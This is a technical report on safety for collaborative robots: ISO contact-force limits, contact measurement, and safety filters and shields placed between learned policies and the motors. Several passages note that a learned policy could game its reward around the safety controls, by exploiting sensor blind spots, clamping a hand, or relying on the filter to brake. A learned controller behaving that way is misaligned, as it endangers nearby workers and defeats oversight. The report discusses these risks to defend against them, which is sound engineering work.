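In the ISO formula, the robot's effective mass is the load plus half the moving mass. The handover arm has 20 kg of moving mass and carries 2 kg parts, so its effective mass is 12 kg. For a worker's hand, which counts as 0.6 kg, the reduced mass μ is 0.57 kg. With a stiffness of 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m, and a force limit of 280 N, the highest speed is 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 m/s.

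The next table repeats the calculation for other parts of the body. Its constants come from the 2016 specification, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). Annex M of the 2025 standard keeps the limits unchanged, according to Zanella and colleagues.

| Body region | Force limit, clamping | Force limit, brief impact | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed, brief impact |
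|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.35 m/s |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg | 1.22 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.58 m/s |
| Lower legs | 130 N | 260 N | 60 N/mm | 75 kg | 0.33 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.13 m/s |

The speed limit for contact with the hand is more than twice the limit for the chest, although the chest is softer, because a free hand is light and moves away on impact. The lower leg of a standing person can't move away, so ISO assigns it the weight of the whole body.

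A trapped hand also can't move away, so for clamping, Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body part as immovable, which makes μ equal to the robot's full 12 kg. Combined with the clamping limit of 140 N, this cuts the permitted speed from 1.35 to 0.15 m/s. A gripper speed well within the limit for a hand in the air could therefore be far over the limit for a hand resting on the bench.

Integrators differ on which contacts count as brief impacts and which as clamping. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), an analysis of how people read the specification, shows that the specification defined a brief impact in two ways, by whether the body part can recoil and by how long the force lasts. If a robot traps a hand, the lower limit applies from the start under the first definition, while the second allows 280 N for the initial peak and doubles the permitted speed to 0.30 m/s. The German accident insurers'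 association DGUV, which helped to develop the limits, follows the second reading. Its *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) allows an initial peak up to the brief-impact limit, as long as the lasting force stays below the clamping limit.

The formula covers only the initial impact because it assumes that no outside force acts on the two masses, whereas a robot's motors keep pushing until something stops them. The safety controls therefore also have to monitor force or torque and stop the arm when the measured value gets too high. DGUV normally expects a monitored speed limit as well, because a fast arm could exceed the force limit before the stop takes effect.

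According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, ISO 10218-2 also requires a reduced-speed function, capped at 250 mm/s. Contact at that speed can still exceed the force limits, although *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* reads the final draft of the standard as treating any contact below it as safe. By the formula, the 12 kg arm moving at 250 mm/s would hit a face with about 123 N, nearly twice the limit, and press a trapped hand with about 237 N, which is acceptable only as a short peak. Reduced speed gives people more time to react, but it doesn't replace an assessment of what the arm can hit.

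### The evidence behind the contact limits

The pressure limits in the table come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. DGUV explains that the limits are the third quartile of the results, meaning that three quarters of the measured thresholds were lower. Most participants would therefore already have felt some pain at the limit.

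The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and mark the threshold of injuries below the lowest grade on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injury severity. The doubling for brief impacts is based on two older papers, which suggested a factor of at least two. DGUV considers all these values sufficiently conservative. But permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so the 1.35 m/s for the hand depends on that factor of two.

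Fraunhofer IFF (2021), a German research institute, reports later studies, run from 2015 to 2019, in which more than 100 volunteers were struck with a pendulum and pinched with a pressure gauge. The results gave separate limits for clamping and brief impact at all 29 points. DGUV's *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* reports that the researchers also had to determine new stiffness values to assess contacts correctly.

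In 2016, ISO wrote that it expected the limits to change in future editions, and DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* mentions the aim of adding verified limits to ISO 10218-2. However, Hartmann and colleagues and Zanella and colleagues both found that the 2025 edition kept the old values. Integrators who follow the standard therefore still rely on a general multiplier for impacts, even though researchers have since measured impacts by body region.

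Pressure matters most where the robot or its load has an edge. On the back of the hand, the clamping limit is about 190 N/cm², so a force of 140 N exceeds it if the contact area is smaller than about 0.74 cm². If the edge has a contact area of 0.2 cm², a force of 38 N reaches the limit. The integrator can round the edge, pad it or slow the robot down.

Sources disagree about whether a larger contact area justifies a higher speed, but it is safer to assume that it doesn't. Zanella and colleagues argue that the force limits assume an area of no more than 1 cm², so doubling the area would allow twice the speed. According to DGUV, however, the force limits have their own origin in injury research and weren't calculated from the pressures. DGUV also requires the force limit to hold when padding has reduced the pressure to almost nothing, since a soft, broad impact can still damage deeper tissue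 or knock someone over. Padding remains useful because it can lower the peak force as well as the pressure.

### Measuring contacts in the finished cell

The two-mass model is a simplification, so the integrator has to check it on the real machine. In the method DGUV describes, a measuring device with a spring, and for some body regions a layer of padding, represents the body part. The integrator mounts the device where a contact could occur, lets the arm run into it, and records force and pressure at least 1,000 times a second. If either value exceeds its limit, the application fails and the integrator lowers the force and speed settings or changes the design.

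The springs don't match real flesh exactly, and IFA has published a conversion table to correct the measured forces. DGUV found in practice that changing the spring made little difference. If the design keeps the robot away from the head and neck, DGUV accepts measurements made with only the 75 N/mm spring, the stiffest of those used for the remaining body regions.

Measurements can justify much higher speeds than the formula does. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) tested arms with and without a padded, touch-sensitive cover. In a clamping case where the specification's formula allowed 0.13 m/s, an arm whose cover triggered the emergency stop could move at 0.45 m/s and stay within the limits. Owners therefore have good reason to measure instead of relying on the formula, but each result applies only to the contact tested.

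Contact forces also vary across a robot's workspace. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two common arms, a UR10e and a KUKA LBR iiwa, down onto a measuring device at different points. The impact forces varied by more than 100 per cent within the workspace, so a measurement at one point could miss a contact twice as hard elsewhere.

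Integrators measure only a selection of contacts. DGUV accepts a few scenarios if the application design and path planning are well prepared. Clamping of the hand or lower arm usually determines the settings. Testing only a few contacts is reasonable for a programmed arm, because an engineer can go through its path and find where the arm comes down towards a surface or passes close to a worker.

DGUV also requires the measurement to ignore any limit on speed or force that isn't a safety function, so the integrator must either switch such limits off or assume the worst case. Even if a learned policy always slowed down near people during testing, the integrator has to measure the contact at the speed the safety controls would allow. Similarly, Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm yield as if it were lighter so that it can move faster, but the integrator can't count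 this reduction in apparent mass unless the controller is safety-rated.

DGUV also calls for new measurements after a change of program or parts. It doesn't specify whether retraining a policy counts as a change of program, but the reason for the rule applies, since retraining can change where the arm goes and which contacts are possible. An integrator who measured only the old policy's typical motions would have to repeat the measurements after every update. Measurements that cover the worst contacts the safety limits allow remain valid after retraining.

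### What each limit assumes about the motion

Each limit depends on some knowledge of how the robot will move. The table lists these assumptions and whether a learned policy breaks them.

| Limit | What the integrator assumes | Does a learned policy break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The controller has the right tool dimensions | Only if it can grip parts in unplanned ways |
| Separation distance | Stopping time and distance are known for every load | Yes, if someone measured them along one path |
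| Calculated contact speed | Half the moving mass plus the load represents the arm | In some poses |
| Measured contact force | Someone can list the likely contacts and test the worst | Yes, unless the tests cover the whole permitted space |
| No contact with the head | The path or the layout keeps the robot away from it | Yes, if the exclusion depends on the path |

Of these limits, a monitored speed limit depends least on the robot's motion, and it holds whatever objective the robot pursues. The safety controller does need the position of the tool's end, and ISO has separate clauses on setting the tool's reference point and the payload. Suppose the arm swings round its base and the monitored point, 0.8 m from the axis, moves at a limit of 1.0 m/s. If the gripper holds a rod that sticks out another 0.2 m, the tip of the rod moves at 1.25 m/s. A programmed robot grips each rod at the same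 point, but a policy may have learned to pick it up by one end. The integrator can allow for this by entering the longest and heaviest load that the gripper could hold in any position.

To set the separation distance, the integrator needs the robot's stopping performance. Pilz notes that designers who measure the response time use the highest of ten measurements. With a learned policy, unless the arm itself enforces a stopping-distance limit, the integrator first has to find the permitted combination of pose, speed and load that gives the longest stop, and measure there.

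The integrator should also use the monitored speed limit in the formula, not the arm's usual speed under the policy. The arm may be accelerating when a person appears. A distance calculated from the 0.5 m/s typical in testing will be too short whenever the arm moves faster.

The mass in the PFL formula depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact. An almost straight arm hardly yields to a push along its length, so in that direction it acts like a much heavier object. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO's half-mass rule is often too cautious, but that in some configurations it understates the real mass and sets the speed limit too high.

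The effect of effective mass on the permitted speed depends on the type of contact. If the effective mass were 24 kg instead of 12 kg, the permitted speed would fall from 1.35 to 1.34 m/s for a free hand, from 0.58 to 0.46 m/s for the chest, and from 0.15 to 0.10 m/s for a clamped hand. A programmer can avoid poses with a high effective mass near people, and some planners do so automatically, but a policy chooses its own poses. The integrator should therefore use the highest effective mass in the permitted space.

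Learned behaviour does the most damage to the assumption that the contacts can be listed. DGUV calls the robot's paths a decisive factor in collaborative operation. It recommends defensive paths, turning edges away from the worker during travel, and keeping large movements away from sensitive parts of the body. An engineer can write these precautions into a program, and an inspector can look for them there. A learned policy contains no path to inspect, even if it behaves the same way in every trial. It might learn to slide a part along the bench and under the worker's hand, which would turn a contact that the integrator assessed as a free impact into clamping.

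The integrator can make most of this assumption hold again by restricting where the arm can move instead of predicting its path. Monitored position limits could keep the handover arm well above the bench wherever a worker's hands might rest, and the robot could collect its parts from a tray out of the worker's reach. The arm then can't trap a hand against the bench, even if the policy would earn a higher reward by doing so. Within the remaining space, the integrator can measure impacts at the speed limit in poses chosen to be as unfavourable as possible.

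This reduces the robot's speed. In the two-mass model, force is proportional to speed, so if the force at a given speed varies by a factor of two across the space, a single speed limit that is safe everywhere has to be half the speed allowed at the most favourable spot. A programmed arm can avoid some of that reduction by keeping to favourable spots. The owner of a learned system has to accept the lower speed, shrink the space further, or show by other means that the policy never uses the poses that produce high forces.

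Hartmann and colleagues suggest, as a subject for research, that a simulation with an accurate model of the arm could find the points where forces are likely to exceed the limits, so that integrators would need fewer physical tests. For a learned policy, developers could also run thousands of simulated handovers and pick out the hardest contacts for testing. The simulations would show which contacts the policy tends to produce, but the speed and position limits would still have to cover contacts that never came up in them.

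DGUV calls for a layout that excludes any contact with the head, even under foreseeable misuse. If the designer can't fully ensure this, the remaining contacts must be as few as possible and within the limits, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. The 2025 standard adds a specific risk assessment for contact with the face and head. In the handover cell, a ceiling on the gripper's height would prevent most head contact, since the safety controller can enforce it whatever the policy commands. But DGUV lists leaning over the work and catching falling parts among the situations designers should expect, and both bring the head down into the arm's space.

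This problem also arises with programmed arms, but their programmers can keep the path low and away from where the worker leans. A reward fitted to workers' preferences may instead favour handovers close to the body. The fixed ceiling doesn't adjust when the worker's head moves, and most industrial cells have no safety-rated sensor that could locate it. In those cells, the integrator must lower the ceiling until a leaning worker is safe, add a transparent screen, or slow the arm to a speed a face can tolerate, which is 0.13 m/s for this arm.

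### Zones and schedules learned from data

Machine learning can also help set the limits or plan around them. Bajrami and colleagues used it to choose the size of a protective field. In SSM, a large field lets the robot move fast, but passers-by often walk into it and stop the robot. With a small field there are fewer interruptions, but the robot must move more slowly or brake harder. The best size depends on how many people pass by, which nobody knows when the cell is new.

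The researchers mounted a camera in working cells at two companies and recorded where people went over several shifts. A neural network located each person, and another step classified them as working at the cell or just passing. The program then replayed these recordings against a set of candidate fields. For each field, it counted the stops that would have occurred and calculated the highest speed the separation formula allows. It recommended the field with the lowest combined penalty for stops and slow running.

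For one cell, the program proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, or almost 18 per cent. With the reaction time, braking rate and allowances from the first example in this section, this would lower the permitted speed from about 1.67 to 1.37 m/s. Productivity nevertheless rose by an average of 9 per cent across the two cells. The sample is small, and confidentiality agreements prevented the researchers from publishing the full data. The gain is also much smaller than one they cite from another group, whose controller adjusted the zones continuously in the laboratory and cut task time by up to 26.5 per cent.

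The camera never controls the robot. A safety engineer reviews the recommendation and puts any new field through the normal acceptance procedure. If the camera misses people, the recommendation may be poor, but the laser scanner still stops the robot at the full distance for its speed. The companies agreed to the trial only on this condition. Even so, the researchers found no further customers, partly because any change to an approved safety concept requires a new risk assessment. They cite a survey of German integrators in which 66 per cent said safety data would help with risk assessment, but only 32 per cent thought it worthwhile to reassess a cell already in operation.

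Schedules can also be learned. In *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), Faroni, Spanò and colleagues taught a robot to choose tasks that keep it out of a worker's way. To collect training data, they let the robot pick tasks at random and recorded where it and the worker were, where each was heading, and how much the safety system slowed the robot down. From these records, a neural network learned to predict the average slowdown over roughly the duration of one task. They didn't give it the safety system's rules, which manufacturers often hide from users.

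The robot picks the available task with the smallest predicted slowdown. A second version plans several tasks ahead by evaluating random sequences. Faroni and colleagues report significantly shorter cycle times in picking and packing. A wrong prediction wastes time, but the unchanged safety system still slows the robot when necessary.

Both studies use data only to choose among options that the standards already permit. Learning can change the size of the field, the speed that goes with it, and the order of the tasks. The walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the separation formula and the required reliability of the safety functions stay fixed, as do the body-region limits wherever the cell uses power and force limiting (PFL). Engineers still have to establish the reaction time and stopping performance for each machine.

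Faroni and colleagues' scheduling method uses the speed that the safety system allows as the reward, so the robot scores highest when the system doesn't slow it down. The reward is usually high because the worker is far away, but it would be just as high if the worker were standing behind a pillar where the sensor couldn't detect them. Their robot chooses from a fixed list of destinations, so it has little opportunity to seek out such blind spots, but a policy that controls every movement would have far more. An integrator who rewards a robot for avoiding slowdowns should therefore use a separate sensor to check how close the robot comes to people.

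## Safety filters between the learned policy and the motors

Once an integrator has chosen limits on speed, distance and force, the controls have to keep the arm within them whatever the policy commands. The simplest way is to stop the arm when it reaches a limit. Other designs use a safety filter, a program that checks or changes each command before the motors carry it out. This takes more sensing and calculation, but the robot can do more work close to people.

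### Stopping the arm at the limit

A safety-rated monitor needs no information from the policy, but it reacts only after the arm has crossed a limit, so the arm overshoots. If the handover arm is accelerating at 2 m/s² when it passes a limit of 1.0 m/s, and the controls take 0.1 s to react, the arm reaches 1.2 m/s before it starts to brake. The integrator therefore has to set the monitored limit below the speed the contact calculation allows.

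A monitor does not help the robot resume its task. If the policy sends the same command after a restart, the arm stops again in the same place. *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) notes that a stop may also leave a person trapped against a wall, although ISO's 2016 specification accepts only a stop as a safe response to contact.

### Keeping a checked stop in reserve

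A shield allows a command only if the arm could still stop safely afterwards. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built one for a six-jointed arm. Their policy chooses a new target for the joints every 200 ms, and the shield repeats the following check every 4 ms:

1. It plans one more short step towards the policy's target, followed by a braking motion that ends with the arm at rest.
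2. It calculates the space the arm would sweep through, and all the space a person could occupy in the same time. The second calculation starts from the measured positions of the person's joints, adds the measurement error and assumes a top speed of 2 m/s.
3. If the two spaces never overlap, the arm carries out the step and holds the new braking motion in reserve.
4. If they do overlap, the arm follows the braking motion that passed the previous check.

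The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and takes a step only if a way to stop after that step has been checked, so it always has a checked way to stop. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its targets, so it still holds if the policy is retrained or its reward changes.

Because the shield checks every 4 ms instead of once per policy command, every 200 ms, it can let the arm move much closer to people. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 40 cm in 200 ms but less than 1 cm in 4 ms.

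Thumm and Althoff trained policies with and without the shield in simulation, using recorded human movements. When the targets were random, both policies reached about 65 per cent of them. The unshielded arm had a dangerous collision in about 20 per cent of attempts, and the shielded arm had none. About 10 per cent of the shielded attempts ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which the researchers count as safe. The remaining 25 per cent ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

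In a second experiment, the person stood in the arm's shortest path. The unshielded policy still collided in about a quarter of attempts late in training and never learned to reach the target. The shielded policy learned to go around the person. Because a collision ended the attempt, the shield also gave the policy more experience to learn from.

*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) tested shielded policies on a wider range of simulated tasks. The best policy for picking and placing objects succeeded almost every time. Handing an object to a person worked only some of the time, and the policies failed to learn to take an object from a person or to stack objects with a person. The paper attributes the weaker results to the difficulty of the manipulation and the complexity of human movement. Every policy ran behind the shield, so the results don't show how much the shield reduced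 performance.

A shield that always stops the arm before contact can't complete a handover. *Human-Robot Gym* therefore includes a mode that slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact, far below the speeds the contact formula allows. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes a faster version, which limits the arm's kinetic energy according to the type of contact. This version assumes the arm could clamp a body part unless it can rule that out, for example because the gap between the arm and the bench is wider than the body part or the arm is moving away from the bench. The handover arm could then move faster in open space than just above the bench, without anyone having to list its contacts in advance.

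This guarantee holds only if the shield has a map of every surface that could trap someone, a known maximum error in locating the person, and a known maximum difference between the planned and actual motion. It also depends on the person not actively moving into a harmful contact, and on no part of the body approaching faster than 1.6 m/s. The current edition of ISO 13855 uses 2.0 m/s for a moving arm or hand, so a quick reach towards a part could exceed the proof's speed limit.

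### Changing the command as little as possible

A control barrier function gives a number h(x) for each state x of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −α × h(x)

where α is a positive constant in the simplest version. At the edge h is zero, so the condition doesn't allow it to fall any further. Inside the safe set h may fall, but more and more slowly as the edge gets closer. At each moment, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's own that meets the condition. If the policy's command already meets it, the filter changes nothing.

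Suppose a gripper is moving straight towards a worker's stationary hand and must stay at least 0.20 m away. Let h be the distance between them minus 0.20 m. If the gripper approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α × h. The table uses α = 2 per second and a policy that always outputs a speed of 0.50 m/s.

| Distance to the hand | h | Highest speed allowed | Actual speed |
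|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 m | 0.50 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter starts to act at 0.45 m, and the gripper slows smoothly from there. If the policy's command also includes sideways movement, the filter leaves that part unchanged, because it doesn't bring the gripper closer to the hand. If the hand moves towards the gripper at 0.50 m/s when they are 0.30 m apart, the highest allowed speed becomes 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30 m/s, so the gripper has to back away.

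This example assumes that the gripper can change speed instantly. A real machine can't, so h has to account for its braking distance. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 6 m/s towards an obstacle 8 m away. The vehicle can brake at up to 5 m/s², but its ordinary controller never brakes. Stopping takes 6²/(2 × 5) = 3.6 m, so a filter that acts only at the last safe moment brakes fully when the obstacle is 3.6 m away. If h is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, and α is again 2, the barrier filter starts braking at 6.6 m and brakes more gently.

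A filter that takes over only at the edge of the safe set can make a machine jerk back and forth. The filter steers the machine back inside, then the ordinary controller regains control and drives it toward the edge again. Barrier functions avoid most of this by acting earlier, but they interfere with some motions that would have been safe.

A barrier function can also limit energy instead of distance. *ContactRL* (2025) places such a filter between a learned policy and the robot's driver software, and caps the gripper's kinetic energy to keep contact forces below 50 N. The energy that produces 50 N depends on what the arm hits. The spring formula behind ISO's contact limits gives about 0.017 J for a hand and 0.05 J for the chest, which is softer. The integrator has to use the lowest value for any body part the arm could reach, and still needs a separate safeguard against motors that keep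 pushing after impact.

### ISO's separation rule as a barrier function

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to speed and separation monitoring. The program predicts how close the robot and the person would come if the robot began a full stop now. It assumes the robot keeps its speed for 0.15 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person's acceleration stays at its last measured value. The barrier function h is the smallest predicted distance minus 0.25 m.

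The researchers compared two versions with a conventional controller that slows the robot along a fixed path. Each controller ran a simulated pick-and-place job for 15,000 seconds, a little over four hours, with the same recorded human movements.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average share of planned speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional separation monitoring | 41 | 100% | 15% |
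| Barrier function, robot free to leave its path | 994 | 62.9% | not applicable |
| Barrier function, robot kept near its path | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The version without a path limit finished the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints and sometimes swerved into the worker's space. A robot that leaves its path to avoid one hazard can create another, such as a collision with a fixture or a second worker. The other version limits how far each joint may stray from the planned path and slows the robot when necessary.

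Much of the gain seems to come from a less cautious assumption about the person. The conventional controller always assumes that the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. With the settings above, a robot approaching at 1.0 m/s needs 1.48 m. If the sensors show the person standing still, the barrier function needs only about 0.60 m. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.88 m in the 0.55 s the robot takes to stop. Nobody reaches walking speed instantly, and the program updates its prediction 500 times a second, but the 0.25 m margin has to absorb any sudden movement. The safety argument also depends on the accuracy of the camera that tracks the person.

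The team then tested the method on a real UR10e arm. At times h was below zero while the arm was still moving towards the person, because the person had approached too quickly for the arm to reverse. The arm was braking or turning away at these moments, and Parma and colleagues suggest increasing the minimum distance. The test shows that a barrier function guarantees safety only when the motors can carry out some command that meets the condition.

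### Which part of the risk a filter reduces

Hess and colleagues relate filters to functional safety with a formula for the rate of severe harm, which has to stay below an acceptable value:

A = P(severe harm) × P(not controllable) × P(critical event) × rate of hazardous behaviour

Hazardous behaviour may lead to a critical event, the system may fail to control that event, and the uncontrolled event may cause severe harm. The probability of each step depends on the step before it. A filter mainly lowers the probability that the system fails to control the event, P(not controllable).

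Suppose the handover policy moves too fast towards the worker's side ten times an hour, and the worker is within reach one time in five. If the safety controls fail to prevent contact in one in 10,000 of the cases where the worker is within reach, and one contact in 100 causes severe harm, then A, the rate of severe harm, is 10 × 0.2 × 0.0001 × 0.01, or two in a million per hour. If a retrained policy moves too fast 100 times an hour, the risk rises tenfold even though the filter is unchanged.

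The learned reward influences how often hazardous behaviour occurs and what kind of critical event follows. An integrator who has measured P(not controllable) with one policy therefore can't assume it will be the same with the next, which may approach from an angle where the filter works less well. A proof that covers every command avoids this problem as long as its assumptions hold.

In the ideal case, Hess and colleagues write, a filter reduces P(not controllable) to zero. They then explain why real filters fall short:

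- The proof covers only the disturbances in the model, and real disturbances may be unknown or change over time.
- Sensors are noisy, and objects can hide people from them. The survey's own mathematics assumes perfect measurements.
- Somebody has to identify the hazards and define the operating conditions beforehand, because a filter can't protect against a hazard that nobody has specified.
- Proving that a set of states is safe can take as much work as validating the controller itself.

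One method finds the largest possible safe set by calculating over a grid of states, but the grid becomes very large for robot arms. An arm with six joints has twelve state variables, a position and a speed for each joint, so even ten grid points per variable would make a trillion points. Thumm and Althoff's shield avoids this calculation by using the stopped arm as its safe state and checking one stopping motion at a time. Predictive filters, which the survey also covers, similarly search for a path to a small set of states already known to be safe.

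Hess and colleagues expect filters to reduce the testing that learned controllers need, because one proof could cover a whole class of situations. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured this reduction against the procedures in current safety standards.

### How the policy and the filter affect each other

A safety filter can prevent every collision and still leave a robot unable to finish its task if the policy doesn't know how to continue after a correction. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* on a real Franka arm with two vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. A barrier filter used a depth camera to locate the obstacle and keep the gripper away from it.

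The researchers trained the models on three kinds of demonstrations: ordinary ones that took the direct path, varied ones that took different paths with nothing in the way, and avoidance demonstrations that went around an obstacle. The table shows how often the arm completed the task in 20 trials.

| Demonstrations and filter | Sponge, π0.5 model | Drawer, π0.5 model | Sponge, GR00T N1.5 model | Drawer, GR00T N1.5 model |
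|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary, with filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied, with filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, with filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The arm hit the obstacle in every trial without the filter, including those in which it completed the task, and in no trial with the filter. But for three of the four combinations in the table, adding the filter to a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations reduced its success rate. The filter pushed the arm into positions that no demonstration had covered, and the policy couldn't resume the task from there. Training on varied demonstrations largely solved this problem, even though the researchers had collected them without the filter or any obstacle.

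The policies still needed the filter after better training. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, the π0.5 policy trained on varied demonstrations avoided collisions in 80 per cent of trials with familiar obstacles and 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones. The policy trained on avoidance demonstrations did worse, at 65 and 35 per cent.

Developers can instead train the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns what happens after a correction. But the policy may then come to rely on the filter. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained a robot arm with a safety filter to reach targets near a moving person. The trained policy performed well, but the filter still had to intervene in 2.5 per cent of steps, or ten times in a full 400-step attempt. Interventions delay the task, but if the reward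 does not otherwise discourage them, a policy can still score well by moving the arm towards a person and relying on the filter to brake. Developers can measure this dependence by turning the filter off in simulation after training and counting the collisions.

Subtracting points for each intervention is meant to reduce interventions, but it also changes what the robot is trying to do. Thumm and colleagues tried it on a simulated mobile robot that had to reach the correct button. A penalty of 0.01 points did not change the number of interventions. With a penalty of 0.1, the policy learned to put avoiding the shield above everything else and performed much worse on the task. The handover arm could avoid most interventions by staying away from the worker, but then it could not do the handover.

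The team also tried training the policy to keep interventions below a set number. This worked for some of the simpler tasks but failed near the moving person, even after extensive tuning. Correcting commands earlier worked better. Before the arm started on a command, a program checked the whole command and a stop at the end of it. If the check failed, the program substituted either a random command that passed or a safe one close to the original. Both methods cut interventions to about 0.25 per cent of steps. Random substitution did not reduce performance, and substituting a close command reduced it only slightly.

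These methods leave the reward unchanged, but fewer interventions don't necessarily mean that the policy has become safer. It may still be commanding the same unsafe motions, which the earlier check now corrects. An integrator who judges a policy by intervention counts should therefore also record the substituted commands.

Some filters depend on the policy they are supposed to check. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes one that works out which object the robot is reaching for from the policy's attention, a record of which parts of the image most influence its output. The filter then removes that object from its list of obstacles. This is reasonable for a cup, which the gripper has to touch. In a handover, though, the policy's attention may well be on the worker's hand, and the filter would then stop protecting the hand. A filter that gets its list of obstacles from a separate source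 doesn't inherit this kind of mistake from the policy.

### Why the number of interventions matters

A demand on the safety controls occurs each time the arm would break a limit without them. Thumm and colleagues point out that frequent interventions can cause abrupt braking, which is uncomfortable for people nearby and hard on the robot. They also note that recovering from a full stop takes time. The number of demands also affects the calculation of a Performance Level.

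The effect is clearest for Category 2, one of the designs in ISO 13849-1. In a Category 2 system, a single channel carries out the safety function, and separate equipment tests that channel at intervals. A failure in the channel goes undetected until the next test. The simplified method in the standard's 2015 edition (clause 4.5.4) assumes that tests are at least 100 times as frequent as demands. Alternatively, the system can test itself at each demand, if it can detect a fault and stop the machine before anyone is in danger.

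The ratio is meant to make it likely that a test detects a fault before the next demand. A fault that occurs at a random time between two tests goes undetected for half the test interval on average. With 100 tests per demand, the chance that a demand arrives in that time is about 0.5 per cent. If demands occur at random and as often as tests, the chance is about 37 per cent.

If a programmed arm triggers its speed monitor once in an eight-hour shift, the system needs to test itself about every five minutes to meet the ratio of 100 tests per trigger. If a learned policy triggers the monitor once a minute, the interval shrinks to 0.6 s. At the rate from Thumm and colleagues' experiment, 2.5 per cent of steps, and with 200 ms per step, the policy would trigger the monitor every 8 s, and the system would have to test itself every 0.08 s. An electronic circuit may be able to run tests that often,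 but a test that has to open a relay can't.

Integrators can avoid the problem by choosing a design with two channels, such as Category 3, in which a single fault doesn't disable the safety function. Frequent demands still wear out mechanical parts, however. For these, ISO 13849-1 calculates the average time to a dangerous failure from the number of operations per year:

average time = B10D / (0.1 × operations per year)

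B10D is the number of operations after which 10 per cent of the parts have failed dangerously. Suppose a contactor has a B10D of one million and the robot runs for 4,000 hours a year. If the contactor opens once per shift, or 500 times a year, its mean time to dangerous failure is 20,000 years. Opening once a minute reduces that to about 42 years, and opening every 8 seconds reduces it to less than 6. Many protective stops leave the contactors closed, so they don't add to this wear, but the integrator has to know which ones open them.

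An engineer can estimate the number of demands for a programmed robot from its program and the habits of the people nearby, but with a learned policy the integrator has to measure that number, and it may change with every retraining. It would be sensible to count demands throughout the robot's life and take the robot out of service if they exceed the number assumed in the calculation. If the Performance Level depends on that number, the counter should be part of the safety controls.

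### A mathematical proof and a Performance Level

A safety filter can have a mathematical proof that its method keeps the robot in a safe set under stated assumptions and still not meet performance level d (PL d), a rating of how reliably the equipment and its software carry out a safety function. A filter can also meet PL d without such a proof.

Parma and colleagues' barrier function has a mathematical argument behind it, but the program was written in Python and ran on a desktop processor. In 0.0004 per cent of control cycles, it didn't find a command within the 2 ms available, and the arm repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, this happens about seven times an hour. One repeated command is probably harmless, so these misses aren't dangerous failures as the standard defines them. But an assessment for PL d would have to cover what happens when several occur in a row, when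 the operating system stalls, or when the camera sends an old image.

A scanner and stop circuit built to PL d can reliably enforce a protective field that is too small, so the integrator has to justify the field's size separately.

Some programs called safety filters have neither kind of evidence. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that learn from data to enforce written instructions. The filters reduced collisions, but when they relied on camera images, the robot still collided in 46 to 72 per cent of trials on two tasks. Such a filter may improve a policy, but it can't replace a safety function.

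Testing can show that a filter helps, but it can hardly establish PL d. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project with Hitachi that surrounded a learned motion planner with several checks and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each check made the robot safer, and the combination worked best, although it sometimes intervened when the planner would have finished safely on its own. Even zero failures in 10,000 scenarios would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that a filter fails in fewer than about 3 in 10,000. If each scenario lasted a minute, that limit would be about one failure in 55 hours, while PL d requires fewer than one in a million hours.

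To reach PL d, a shield or barrier function would need safety-rated sensors that locate people, a computer that always finishes the calculation in time, and software developed to the standard. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to sell certified systems for tracking people, which removes one obstacle.

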